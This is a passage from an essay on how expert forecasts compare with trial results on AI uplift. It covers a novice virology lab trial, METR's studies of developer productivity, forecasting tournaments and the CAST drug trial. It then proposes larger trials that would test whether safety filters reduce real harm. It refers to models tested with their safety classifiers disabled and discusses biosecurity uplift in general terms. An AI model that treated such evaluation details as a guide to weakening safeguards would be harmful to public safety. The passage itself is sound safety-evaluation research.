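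The virologists' predictions look better on uplift, the measure that matters for a safeguard on an AI model. Their medians imply that AI would raise success by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. Using a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated an increase of about a third for the three core tasks, though the range of their estimate includes both predictions. The superforecasters would have been the better source for a company that wanted to know how many beginners could do the work, but this trial gives no good reason to prefer them for predicting how much the company's model would add.

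### How the result changed estimates of risk

The same 77 people had estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% (1 in 20,000) or less and another quarter said 1% or more. These quartiles differ by a factor of 200. For someone at the lower quartile, an expensive safeguard against such an outbreak would be hard to justify.

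The median was no higher than in the institute's earlier survey, although a model had since passed the virology test that the earlier experts expected to raise it to 1.5%. The panels and questions were not identical, so the earlier experts might still have raised their estimates as they had forecast. But a test may well seem less alarming once a model has passed it and no disaster has followed. An agreement to tighten safeguards when models pass a particular test would at least prevent people from quietly changing their minds about what the test meant.

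Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The revisions were small, but this is reasonable because beginners with chatbots are only one possible source of an outbreak. The question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people. Parry and colleagues asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median risk in that case was 0.7%, a little over twice the original 0.3%. Suppose that a share f of the risk rises in proportion to beginners' success and the rest stays the same. A fivefold rise in success then multiplies the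 total by

(1 − f) + 5f = 1 + 4f

Setting this equal to 0.7/0.3 gives an f of about one third. On this crude reading, the forecasters thought most of the risk came from things the trial did not measure.

Their estimates were also much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial and the other forecasts helped build consensus. But because the forecasters saw both, we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the trial. In the 2011 Zurich experiment, the students' answers also moved closer together after they saw one another's, but did not become significantly more accurate.

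The forecasters expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Nobody appears to have published such a repeat yet.

### Experienced programmers and AI tools

Experts made a similar mistake about programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each task.

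The developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and after the trial they believed the cut had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' predictions were further off, even though the researchers paid them for accuracy. The 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, with or without AI, but they had the direction of AI's effect wrong. An analyst who weighted them by their performance on questions about task length, as in Cooke's classical model, would have wrongly trusted their forecasts of AI's effect. The trial is also why METR was so sceptical of Anthropic staff's judgements about how much AI helped them.

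The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the effect could have been small. These developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the result to other programmers or to later models.

That warning was sensible. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both included no effect.

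METR considers these data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

This can hide a large effect. Suppose developers hold back a third of their tasks, and AI halves the time those take but saves only 4% on the rest. If the tasks are equally long, AI saves about 19% overall, but the experiment would show a saving of only 4%. METR therefore thinks the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

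The returning developers' new result is close to the 24% saving that the original group wrongly predicted a year earlier. The intervals are wide, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, a trial that refutes a belief about one generation of AI tools may be weak evidence about the next.

### Whether the errors run in one direction

Benchmark results suggest adjusting expert forecasts of AI progress upward, although these two trials alone might lead an official to discount expert claims about AI. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models had scored significantly higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and superforecasters had underestimated progress the most.

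The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate change and nuclear war.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which experts and superforecasters predict AI's progress and effects. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median forecasts for benchmarks are low, but individual forecasts vary widely. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in a programming benchmark by 2030.

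The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round, which asked about near-term progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete and about AI's effect on society by 2040. Researchers can score the first set of answers fairly soon, but they can't score the second in time to help anyone choosing safeguards this decade.

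Another group's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

People seem to expect AI to pass tests later than it does, and to overestimate how much it will help someone do a job. In biology, for example, experts thought AI would not pass the virology test until after 2030, then expected far more beginners to succeed in the laboratory with its help than did. This may be partly because tests leave out much of what makes a job hard. But the pattern rests on a handful of studies, and revenue does not fit it well, because companies presumably pay for AI that they expect to be useful in practice.

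If the pattern holds, expert estimates can't all be corrected in the same way, because lowering them would improve predictions of laboratory success but worsen predictions of test scores. A panel should therefore separately estimate the model's test score, how much it helps a person, and the resulting harm. Otherwise, a company that relies on experts' timelines may not have safeguards ready when a test result calls for them, and may also overestimate how much the model could help a beginner.

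The superforecasters tend to expect little change, which probably explains their mixed record. Their forecasts were accurate for the laboratory trial, where little happened, but they underestimated the large changes on benchmarks. Their accuracy on past questions therefore depends partly on which questions the organisers chose.

### A heart treatment that increased deaths

Trials in medicine have also tested whether accepted measures prevent the harm they target. Many patients have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those patients are more likely to die. Drugs such as flecainide suppress the extra beats. Clinicians in the 1980s were optimistic that these drugs would prevent many sudden deaths, according to *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators*.

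The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 755 patients to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo. Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms were 3.6 times as frequent.

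The doctors had evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but not that they reduced deaths. They knew that patients with extra beats died more often, and inferred that suppressing the beats would save lives. According to *Premature ventricular contractions*, a 1992 review of the evidence concluded that the beats may be a sign of hidden heart disease and not contribute to deaths themselves. A drug can remove a sign of disease without treating the disease. These drugs also had a dangerous effect on damaged hearts.

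An AI developer that counts blocked requests has a similar problem, since blocking more requests need not mean fewer attacks. CAST does not show that filters are useless, let alone that they cause the harm they are meant to prevent. It also can't show how often accepted practices fail, because it is a case that became famous for its shocking result.

Experts then applied the trial's result too broadly. CAST had included only heart attack survivors, but guidelines extended its warning, without relevant data, to related drugs and other kinds of heart disease, according to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*. An official would make the same mistake by citing the 2025 laboratory trial as proof that the models of late 2026 are harmless.

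### The missing trials of safeguards

CAST measured whether a treatment prevented deaths, but no published trial seems to have compared harm with and without a safeguard for the severe AI risks that most worry these experts. Researchers have tested beliefs about what models can do, how much they help beginners and how much time they save programmers. The estimate that safeguards would cut the risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% remains untested.

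The laboratory trial could not test the effect of safeguards, because Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers switched off. Tests of safeguards usually measure refusals. For example, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark for whether models refuse high-risk biological requests while still answering legitimate ones. It found very large differences between models, with the strongest protections in a few capable proprietary ones. This is useful for comparing filters, but a refusal is an intermediate result and doesn't show whether the safeguard prevents harm.

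Researchers could get closer by repeating the laboratory trial with filtered and unfiltered models. However, a good filter should not block the harmless tasks in that trial, and setting dangerous ones would be unethical. Researchers could get around this by adjusting the filter to treat the harmless virus as dangerous, then testing whether beginners can still make it.

The trial would also have to be much larger. Suppose an unfiltered model raises success from 6.6% to 12.3%, and the filter removes that entire increase. By the usual formula, the trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If the unfiltered model gives beginners no real help, even a very large trial would find the same success rate with a perfect filter as with a useless one.
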